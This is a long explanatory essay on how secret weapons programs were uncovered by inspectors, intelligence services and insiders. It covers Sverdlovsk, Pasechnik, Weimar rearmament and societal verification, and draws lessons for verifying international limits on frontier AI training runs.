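# How secret weapons programs were discovered, and what insiders could reveal about hidden AI training

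## What has to be found, and who can find it

Some states have signed arms-control agreements and secretly kept building the weapons they had agreed to limit or give up. Other governments found out through inspectors, their intelligence services and people inside the programs, often through more than one of these. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and kept a large secret program going. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Other governments gained solid knowledge of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described it.

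Artificial intelligence may pose the same problem. Some governments and researchers want international rules on how companies and states build the most powerful AI systems, possibly including a limit on the computation used to build them. A state that accepted such a limit could still break it secretly, and the other parties would need a way to find out.

### Checking a declaration, and ruling out everything else

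Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It usually starts from a declaration, in which a state lists its stocks, factories or sites. Establishing that nothing is missing from the list is much harder than checking that the list is accurate. Undeclared activity is restricted work that a state has not reported to the body that checks the agreement.

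South Africa is a good illustration because it cooperated. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, began dismantling them in 1990, and in 1993 opened its records to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* describes the inspections that followed. Inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage and that weapons work had stopped at the declared sites. To check whether the declaration was complete, they had to use historical records to recalculate the enrichment plant's daily production over its whole life, compare the uranium that went in with what came out, and interview the staff. The result agreed with the declaration to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 percent of the total. The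 IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so even with a cooperative country and good records, the remaining uncertainty was close to one weapon's worth.

When a country won't cooperate, however, inspectors don't know where to look. The National Academies point out that purpose-built nuclear bunkers stand out in satellite photographs, but that a cheating state would hide its weapons in an ordinary warehouse. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. The weapons' radiation can be detected from about 100 metres away at most, and shielding shortens that distance.

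A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden site exists, and they run a search that would find such a site half the time. If the search finds nothing, their estimate should fall only to 11 percent. A search that would find the site nine times in ten would lower it to about 2 percent. In general, if p is the starting estimate and d is the chance that the search finds a site that exists, the new estimate is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

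A full declaration helps with the harder task in one way. If a state has listed every weapon it owns and inspectors have tagged each one, any untagged weapon is a violation, whatever the excuse. A register of large computing sites would work the same way. The owner of an unregistered site would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to show what the site was being used for.

### Inspectors, intelligence services and insiders

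An inspection is a visit to a site by people who have a right to be there under an agreement. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, read records, install cameras and seals, and question staff. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses who does this work in a database of 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Treaties with many members use an international body's staff in nearly half of cases. The IAEA, one such body, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

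Most of these visits are to declared sites. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, in which one party requests a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to make such accusations when a great power backs the suspect.

Intelligence services can collect information without the other side's permission. Part of it comes from national technical means, which are satellites, signal interception and other sensors that a state operates on its own. Ten clauses in the treaty database, all in two-party treaties, oblige the parties not to interfere with these sensors. Writing on AI sometimes uses the term more loosely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any method that a government can use alone, including whistleblowers and customs data. The other part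 is human intelligence, the information that a service obtains from people, including agents who are still in their jobs.

An insider is anyone who knows of a secret program through working in it, supplying it or governing it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports a violation to an authority or to the public, whether or not they leave the country. An engineer who reported a violation to an international inspectorate and stayed in her job would be a whistleblower. A defector is an insider who leaves their state and gives its secrets to another, as Pasechnik did.

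These channels overlap. An agent inside a program is an insider, even if the official history credits the intelligence service that ran him. Inspectors also depend on insiders. South Africa, for example, gave the IAEA a list of the people who had worked on its bombs and allowed it to interview them. Intelligence services, in turn, tell inspectors where to look. A fair tally therefore has to record, for each discovery, who had the knowledge and who passed it to the outside.

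The overlap also matters for the design of an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checking, which it describes as largely independent. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use devices that monitor the chips from outside, and the other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These last three are probably not independent of one another. A government that vets its staff well, keeps the group small and has power over their families weakens whistleblowing, interviews and much of human intelligence at the same time. Within these three layers, only satellites and intercepted messages are unaffected.

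### Four steps of discovery

Discovery happens in steps, and a different channel may be responsible for each, so "Who discovered it?" is often a bad question. First suspicion comes when somebody outside has a specific reason to think that a violation exists. Location means identifying the site. Proof is evidence that a skeptical third government would accept: a sample, a document, an admission, or testimony supported by other evidence. Public exposure comes when the accusation becomes known beyond governments and inspectorates.

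A channel can be strong on one step and useless on another. A satellite photograph may show exactly where a building is but not what happens inside, and a technician who knows exactly what happens there may be unable to prove it. There can also be long gaps between steps. An intelligence service that learns of a site from an agent may keep quiet for years to protect him, so the public may find out long after the service has proof, or from someone else who never knew of the agent.

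### What a frontier training run consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers while working through text and other data, until the model performs well. A frontier run produces a model at or near the best of its day. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one with 25 zeros.

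Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 chips finish 10^25 operations in 29 days. Each chip draws 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the cluster needs about 14 megawatts, as much as some 12,000 American homes.

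Developers have since gone far beyond 10^25. A run of 10^27 would occupy 300,000 H100s for a little over three months and draw about 420 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized gas power station. Newer chips do more computation per chip and per watt, so analysts state capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

The chips sit in a data center, a building or campus with its own cooling and usually its own high-voltage connection. They have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so it helps to put them close together. The work involves researchers who design the model, engineers who keep the cluster running through daily hardware failures, and managers who approve the money, as well as builders, chip suppliers and electricity firms outside the company.

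Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They add that a technical limit may not match the danger it is meant to prevent. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a FLOP limit would allow more capable models every year unless the parties lowered it.

### Three ways to hide one

A hidden training run is one that exceeds an agreed limit and that its owner conceals from the other parties. The simplest kind takes place in an undeclared data center. Heat and electricity use can reveal such a site, but Wasil and colleagues list ways to mask both, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant.

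Using a declared data center for undeclared work would be easier than hiding a data center. The building draws about the same power whether its chips are running a permitted job or a forbidden one, so satellite images would reveal little. The evidence would be in the activity logs, the code and what the staff know. Not all of the staff would know what the work was for, since a technician can replace failed chips without knowing which model the data center is training.

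An owner could also spread the training over many small sites, each of which might pass for an ordinary server room. Communication between chips would be slower, and something could go wrong in more places. Chip purchases would then be one of the better leads, and customs records may show more than photographs.

In all three versions, finding the site would prove less than it did with weapons, unless the agreement makes an unregistered site itself a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

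### International agreements in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI training is in force. There are only declarations and proposals, most of them from the past three months.

In September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a statement asking UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the statement. The list of signers includes neither the United States nor China.

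The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), carries the names of nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training. The text sets no limit on the size of a training run, does not require developers to declare runs, and creates no inspectorate. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The policymakers promise to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, to report well-founded concerns about systemic risks without legal or workplace retaliation. The text does not mention asylum or rewards.

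Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

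Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. A White House official said in September that Washington planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's coverage dated 4 December, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

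### The question in dispute

If governments negotiate a real limit, they will have to decide how much to rely on insiders. The National Academies concluded that human intelligence, such as a leak from someone who knew about the hidden stocks, was the surest way to locate a secret nuclear store, because a warehouse full of warheads is small, quiet and needs few staff. A large data center is none of those things, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their proposed AI inspectorate on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections as the backstop. Their design has no channel for insiders. But a forbidden run inside a registered data center is much more like the warehouse, so the case for human sources applies there too.

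Baker and colleagues take a position in between. They regard whistleblower programs as simple, well precedented and ready sooner than the monitoring hardware, much of which has yet to be built or tested. But they consider it unclear how well such programs would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Whether insiders are the main way violations are discovered or one of several is partly a historical question, and the record of secret weapons programs is the best evidence available on it.

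## The case for insiders: from "inspection by the people" to societal verification

The idea that ordinary people could help check an arms-control agreement is nearly as old as nuclear weapons. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, trace it to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb. Two Americans independently developed it into a detailed proposal in the late 1950s, when governments were arguing over a ban on nuclear tests. Lewis Bohn described it in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Seymour Melman, who taught industrial management at Columbia University, called his version "inspection by the people".

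### Many hands, one leak

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, considered a ban on making large missiles, with the United States as the test case. He estimated that a cheating state would want 200 to 400 of them, enough to devastate a large country, within about two years. An intercontinental missile took about 400,000 hours of labor, so the program would need 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. That total includes people who made the metal and supplied the power, most of whom would not know what their work was for. But thousands of others would have to assemble, test, move and install the weapons.

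Most ways of inspecting objects had gaps. Aerial photographs could show a missile factory but not a finished missile under camouflage. Auditors could miss secret spending, since American officials could already hide individual allocations of up to $100 million in the federal budget. Two of Melman's contributors tried to calculate a factory's past output from its inputs, but their estimates were probably too inaccurate to verify a declared stockpile.

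Melman thought people could fill these gaps, because "defection by even one man from a clandestine effort would reveal its existence". He went further in an article that same year, writing that a single leak about a secret stockpile "would be sufficient to frustrate its use", according to Bansak (2012). But the history in Melman's own book shows that a program can be revealed without being stopped.

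Under Bohn's plan, the agreement would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would have a right to broadcasting time and newspaper space, which it would use to tell people what to look for, such as machining to unusually fine tolerances, university workshops turning out missile parts, or certain kinds of accident. People would report by post. Inspectors would constantly mail test letters to their own office from all over the country, and a missing letter would be a warning. Anyone who reported would automatically come under the inspectorate's protection, which might include help in moving abroad. Bohn called this "non-physical" inspection, because inspectors would be looking for what people knew.

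Melman tested his system by asking three teams of technically trained people, none of them soldiers or officials, to plan ways around it. They found secret production of complex weapons very difficult, which fits the argument from numbers. But one team concluded that the most promising method was to hide weapons while the agreement was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. The team said as few as six men could operate some of the weapons. The argument from numbers is therefore much stronger against a state that has to build weapons in secret than against one that only has to hide weapons it already has.

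Ordinary workplace secrecy also weakens inspection by the people. Melman pointed out that many factory workers never learn what their parts are for, and that the wartime atomic bomb project had relied on this. Having many participants helps only if enough of them know what they are working on.

### Secret rearmament in Weimar Germany

To learn how secret arms production had succeeded in the past, Melman commissioned two histories. Emil Gumbel, a German statistician and pacifist, wrote about Germany under the Weimar Republic, the democracy of 1919 to 1933. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The army evaded those limits from the early 1920s, with the government's complicity. It hid weapons in hollow walls and kept others moving around the country as railway freight, so that no warehouse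 ever held them. German firms also built aircraft in the Soviet Union and designed submarines in the Netherlands.

The Allies had 337 inspectors in Germany, according to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*. They oversaw the destruction of more than 33,000 cannon, but German liaison officers warned sites of visits in advance. HistClo's *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, an amateur history page that summarizes Gumbel's chapter, describes other ways that information got out. The Allied commission paid cash for tips about hidden arms. In October 1926, dock workers at Stettin grew suspicious of three Soviet ships, insisted on seeing the cargo, and found about 350,000 illegal grenades for the German army. French and German newspapers published extensive evidence. The dockers could expose the program because they handled its goods, though they had no part in planning it.

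German courts treated such disclosures as treason. In March 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser that accused the army of secretly developing an air force and working with the Red Army. In November 1931 the supreme court sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison. The defense had called 19 witnesses to show that foreign governments already knew what the article described. The court refused to hear any of them, according to AStA RWTH Aachen, a German student body, and ruled that a citizen must stay loyal and may not denounce treaty violations on his own initiative. The case was one of several against pacifist journalists who reported on illegal arms. Tscheu (2024) examines the court's judgments in the 400-page study *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*. Heidelberg University dismissed Gumbel after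 eight years of controversy over his politics, and he went to France.

Weimar Germany therefore supports half of Melman's argument. People with little power repeatedly revealed the secret, at great risk to themselves, but the program continued. The Allied commission wrote in its final report that "Germany has never disarmed, and never had the intention of disarming", which suggests that the Allies had the information but lacked the will to act on it. Britain and France disagreed about how hard to press Germany, and a conference of Allied ambassadors could veto the commission's decisions.

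Melman drew a different lesson, about loyalty. Many Germans regarded any help to the inspectors as betrayal. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes public support for rearmament to resentment of a one-sided treaty and to postwar poverty. Bergien (2008), in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, finds that the illegal mobilization plans had wide support nationally and locally, and that civil servants cooperated with the army in the name of national defense.

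The other history, by Gershon Rivlin, was a harder case for the argument. It described the Jewish underground army in Palestine under British rule, which ran secret workshops, the largest with staffs of a hundred or more. The British searched roads, ports and homes but found no more than one percent of the illegal arms. Many people were involved, but apparently none informed. Former operators told Melman that their leaders knew of no proven British agent in the organization. Melman concluded that technical inspection was of little use against a population so united. He proposed building a competing loyalty by teaching people that the agreement protected everyone and that breaking it was a crime against humanity.

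### Would people report their own government?

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, tried to measure whether that loyalty already existed. In March 1958 George Gallup's polling institute, its foreign affiliates and a Japanese newspaper interviewed 3,629 people in six countries for Evan. The interviewers asked people whether they favored a world body to inspect every country for secret bombs and missiles, whether everyone should have a duty to report attempts to make them, and whether they would personally report such an attempt in their own country. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

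| Country | People interviewed | Favor the inspection body | Favor a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal, but in the United States it rose. Americans who opposed the inspection body often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report talked about obeying the law. Scientists and engineers, who are the most likely to recognize a weapons program, seemed especially willing to report one, with 84 percent saying they would, against 69 percent of everyone else. But the survey included only 51 of them. Evan also pooled them across countries where overall willingness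 to report differed widely, so part of the gap may reflect which countries they came from.

The samples had other faults. In Japan, 43 percent of those interviewed were college graduates, and in India only 61 of the 250 were women. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, found a more serious problem in the wording. The question asked what people would do if "someone" in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons. Portnoy doubted that everyone took this to include their own government, which is the most likely violator. The question also didn't mention prison or any other risk of reporting.

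Evan accepted that opinions on a new and hypothetical question predict behavior poorly. Melman replied that support would still be massive if even half of those who said yes acted on it. His point is fair, since only a few people need to come forward, but they must be people who know the secret. The poll measured the general public, whereas a government chooses who works on a hidden program and can choose for loyalty.

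### Writing it into law

Several authors drafted rules to make reporting legal, safe and attractive. *World Peace Through World Law*, by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed a revised UN Charter that would require anyone with information about a violation to give it to a UN inspection service immediately. The General Assembly would set rules for rewards and for asylum, which would extend to the person's family, and no nation could penalize anybody, directly or indirectly, for reporting. Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the international agency. Each government would also have to publicize that law at home, and failure to do so would itself be a major violation.

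Szilard put his version into a satirical story, "The Voice of the Dolphins", in 1961. The person who reported a violation would receive a million dollars, tax-free. The accused government would pay it, and would get the money back if the report proved false. Informers could walk into an office with their families, make a statement and receive asylum. (Later reward schemes mostly pay out of fines or public funds.)

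The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, even accepted the principle. At a question session in September 1960, a scientist asked if he would agree to turn whole populations into an inspection force that reported to an international agency, and he replied that he would sign such a proposal at any time. No agreement followed, and by the late 1960s the idea had dropped out of the debate. Bansak blames the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments check without anyone's cooperation.

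Portnoy revived the idea in 1971, during the first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles, and asked what it would take to work. He listed four conditions:

1. Enough people must be willing to report.
2. They must have a safe and accessible way of doing so.
3. A willing person must be likely to learn of a violation and recognize it as one.
4. The body that receives the reports must be able to tell whether they are true.

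Portnoy thought willingness to report was the hardest thing to secure, and he doubted that the lawyers' proposals would secure it. A hostile government could stop a reward from reaching an informer or refuse to let him leave. A legal duty to report would probably do little either, because people who face two contradictory government policies tend to do nothing. Portnoy had more confidence in agreements that people consider good for their own country. He quoted a study of treaties from 1919 to 1939, which found that states broke the treaties imposed on them and mostly kept the ones they had negotiated. This would explain much of what happened under the Treaty of Versailles, which was imposed on Germany. But it also means that insiders are most willing to report on the agreements their government has the least reason to break.

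Portnoy thought Melman's test letters were sufficient for the reporting channel. Other writers had suggested telephone offices for anonymous calls and even a free radio transmitter in every household, but he expected governments to reject anything so intrusive.

He showed that the number of people who would know about a violation depends on what the agreement limits, and that the stricter the limit, the fewer people it takes to violate it in a meaningful way. The superpowers were discussing a freeze at more than 1,000 land-based missiles each and more than 500 at sea. Nobody could add enough weapons to upset that balance without many thousands of people knowing. But if an agreement abolished nuclear weapons, a small group of scientists and politicians could break it by assembling three or four warheads that fit into suitcases.

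False reports could also ruin the system. A government planning to cheat might flood the inspectorate with them, and a steady run of ambiguous reports could cause repeated crises. Portnoy modeled the final condition on the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent without even asking the accused government to comment. A report of an arms violation would go first to a rival power, which would compare it with its own satellite photographs and espionage. If suspicion remained, the accused state would have to explain itself, and inspections or sanctions might follow. Portnoy recognized that a rival might demand an inspection in order to spy, so he recommended that popular reporting start as a supplement to other methods.

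### A right and a duty

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project during the war and later co-founded the Pugwash conferences of scientists, took up the idea when the Cold War ended. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that technical checks would be good enough for treaties that left each side a few percent of its nuclear weapons, but not for abolition, because a state that hid a handful of bombs in a disarmed world could blackmail everyone else. He called the missing component societal verification, and proposed a treaty that would require every member state to make reporting violations "the right and the civic duty of the citizen" under its own law.

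Part of Rotblat's plan concerned insiders. Scientists' organizations would keep a register of people with the relevant skills and notice when one of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also watch for academic projects without a clear justification and for unusually large purchases of equipment.

The clause was Rotblat's answer to the treason objection. He cites the exile of Andrei Sakharov, the imprisonment of Mordechai Vanunu and the execution of the Rosenbergs as cases in which governments punished people for putting humanitarian needs above national law. The Rosenbergs, who passed secrets to another state, fit this description poorly. If the treaty became domestic law, a citizen who reported a violation would be obeying that law. The stigma of disloyalty would fade as people came to feel a loyalty to mankind beyond the one they owed their nation. But a government that secretly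 breaks the treaty's main rule can also break the clause on reporting, because it controls the police and the courts.

Rotblat dealt with this by considering Saddam Hussein's Iraq. If Iraq refused to join, other states would take the refusal as a sign that it wanted the bomb, and would impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. Portnoy had similarly argued that suppressing reports would itself be evidence of cheating. Both replies show how a clause could make it riskier for a state to silence people, but the clause would not protect the first engineer who walked into the office, or her relatives. Melman had already conceded that inspection in the Soviet sphere could not rely on important help from the public. Vladimir Pasechnik had to leave the country to reveal the Soviet biological program.

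Rotblat disagreed with his predecessors about money and anonymity. He thought that rewards might encourage false reports, and that reporting should come from moral conviction. To stop hoaxes, he would have ignored anonymous reports and looked into each informant's good faith before acting. This would make the system more reliable, but it would exclude the people with the most to fear, for whom the anonymous telephone offices had been meant.

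In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, by Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, the Indian analyst Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan argues that people in many developing countries regard arms control as an instrument of Western domination, and that those who took part in societal verification would look unpatriotic even if they broke no law. She thinks it may be irresponsible to encourage citizens of some countries to try. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim of Malaysia doubts that a legal duty such as Rotblat's would work by itself and expects more from professional self-interest. After the authorities investigated a Malaysian engineering firm over parts for Libya's uranium program, Malaysia passed an export law with heavy penalties, which gave engineers their own reason to care about violations.

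### The "surest way" to find a hidden store

The strongest endorsement of human sources from a scientific body came in 2005, when the National Academies concluded that they are the surest way to locate a secret store. The Academies noted that senior people had defected even from Iraq and North Korea, and that the Soviet Union had learned many technical details of the American bomb from people connected with the project. They recommended confidential interviews with people likely to know of violations. They also described legal measures similar to Rotblat's, under which states would forbid their citizens to take part in violations, require them to report any they knew of, and guarantee immunity to those who reported them.

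"Surest" is relative to methods that the same study considered poor, and the study warned against assuming a high probability that anyone would discover hidden stocks. The list of leaks is also biased, since it cannot include secrets that nobody betrayed. The study says that the United States apparently kept some major programs secret. Its argument about deterrence is stronger. A government can screen its staff, but it can never be certain that everyone will always stay loyal, so it has to plan for a possible leak. The likelihood of a leak depends on the number of people and years involved.

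### Left out of the 2017 ban treaty

No arms-control treaty has adopted Rotblat's clause. The best opportunity came in 2017, when a UN conference negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for the states that join. Zia Mian, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser, then all at Princeton University, proposed a Rotblat clause that would give citizens ways to report violations and protect those who did. Mian and Glaser later wrote, in a workshop report with Al-Sayed, that the clause "was not agreed", but they gave no reason.

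The circumstances suggest some reasons why the treaty has no clause on citizen reporting. The three researchers had no vote, and their working paper for the conference is dated 22 June, about two weeks before delegates adopted the treaty on 7 July. The nuclear-armed states, whose citizens would have had the most to report, stayed away. Delegates left most decisions about verifying disarmament to an international authority that members would designate later, so no body yet existed to receive a citizen's report. A reporting clause would also have required members to change their secrecy and treason laws. The treaty does require members to punish people who take part in forbidden activities, but it doesn't protect people who reveal them.

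### Watching other people's governments

Civilian monitoring has grown a great deal since Rotblat wrote, mostly in a form he did not have in mind. Researchers outside government study commercial satellite pictures and public records, look for suspicious buildings and publish what they find. In 2012 Bansak imagined whole populations helping to monitor a nuclear test ban with earthquake-detecting apps on their phones. These methods rely on what outsiders can observe, so, like government satellites, they can miss what happens inside a building.

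Al-Sayed and colleagues organized a workshop at Princeton in 2023 to compare this work with Rotblat's proposal. They observe that most of the analysts live in the United States and Western Europe and tend to focus on countries that Washington and its allies already suspect. Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to a treaty. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that without that purpose, citizen monitoring may increase distrust between states.

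They take human rights work as a better model because investigators there have established law to apply and shared standards for turning a video or testimony into evidence. The nuclear field has no equivalent, and still no treaty entitles a person inside a weapons program to report a violation.

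## The Soviet biological weapons program and other secrets that insiders broke

The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest evidence for relying on insiders. Satellites, intercepted messages and diplomacy failed for more than a decade to show whether it existed, until Vladimir Pasechnik defected and confirmed that it did. But no insider has revealed what the army's own laboratories did, and Western inspectors never got into them.

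### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. A British draft had also banned research and provided for some verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The treaty gave nobody the right to visit a laboratory. A member that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

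According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. Foreigners learned about the early work mainly from human sources. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked at military facilities. The information they collected, some useful and some false, reached the Americans in 1945.

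Around 1971 the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger program based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for a field in which the Soviet Union was far behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. The United States had given up its own program in 1969, but Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Moscow considered the treaty worthless because it didn't believe the Americans had really stopped.

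In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set up and funded an organization that became known as Biopreparat and passed for a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Davis, a British specialist who later helped to inspect it, estimates that about 15 percent of the activity at its sites was genuinely civilian. He also estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height, and that the Defense Ministry's own biological facilities employed about 15,000 more. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, an obituary of Pasechnik, gives a lower figure of several thousand scientists and technicians. The difference may be partly because Davis includes workshops, garages and cover operations.

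Far fewer people officially knew what the work was for. Biopreparat explained it differently to three groups. It told local people that an institute did civilian research, and it told many employees that the institute was developing defenses against germ attacks. Only people with a special clearance learned that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. If the same ratio held across 50,000 people, about 360 would have had official knowledge. Many others could probably guess, and Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the program, thought that only a child could have failed to understand.

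Soviet newspapers reported that the convention had taken effect but left out the articles that banned the weapons. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. Military scientists knew about it, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating and that their own job was to defend the motherland. This weakens the argument that a program with many employees will soon leak, because people have little reason to report a violation if they have never heard of the rule or think the other side has already broken it.

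### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

The program's first serious exposure came from an accident. In April and May 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news got out. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés ran a short report claiming that a germ accident had killed thousands. A CIA report the same month cited an émigré who put the deaths at 40 to 60. At least 68 people died, so the émigré's estimate was much closer.

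Analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and evidence that the defense minister had visited. The sensors had collected all this months earlier, but nobody recognized it until people who had talked to residents gave the analysts a reason to look. None of those people had worked in the program, so they were not insiders.

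Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, so American analysts supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the American explanation. He saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the reports, most of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had also noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet account "completely plausible", and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

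Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him visit in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax does to the chest. Scientists had also rediscovered research from the 1950s in which inhaled spores took weeks to cause illness, so the late deaths no longer needed a separate explanation. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

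That proved there had been a leak, but the two sides still disagreed about its size. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put the figure at up to 10 kilograms, which would mean a weapons plant. The map of deaths could locate the source but couldn't show what the building was for. People from the program later explained that it housed an anthrax production unit, where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on a vent.

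### What Pasechnik told the British

By the mid-1980s, American and British intelligence had gathered extensive information on suspected Soviet germ work, but few senior officials paid attention to it. According to Davis, Western governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after 1972, and in 1979 a senior British official called any biological threat "nebulous". Davis calls this attitude nuclear blindness, the belief that only the size of the explosion matters.

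Pasechnik defected in late October 1989. (Zilinskas gives March, but the Kremlin's reaction and most other accounts fit October.) He ran the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, so he could describe the network's purpose, organization and cover story, and its attempts to make germs that resist treatment. Satellite photographs could show none of this, and the equipment itself had legitimate uses, since an aerosol chamber may serve defensive research and a fermenter may make vaccine. He was also too senior to dismiss as a rumor-monger. His account finally brought the matter to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, fourteen and a half years after the convention took effect.

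The Soviet side is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept copies of the papers. Hoffman (2010) published several of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Soviet officials realized at once that Pasechnik could expose them. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the diplomats withdrew the idea the next day.

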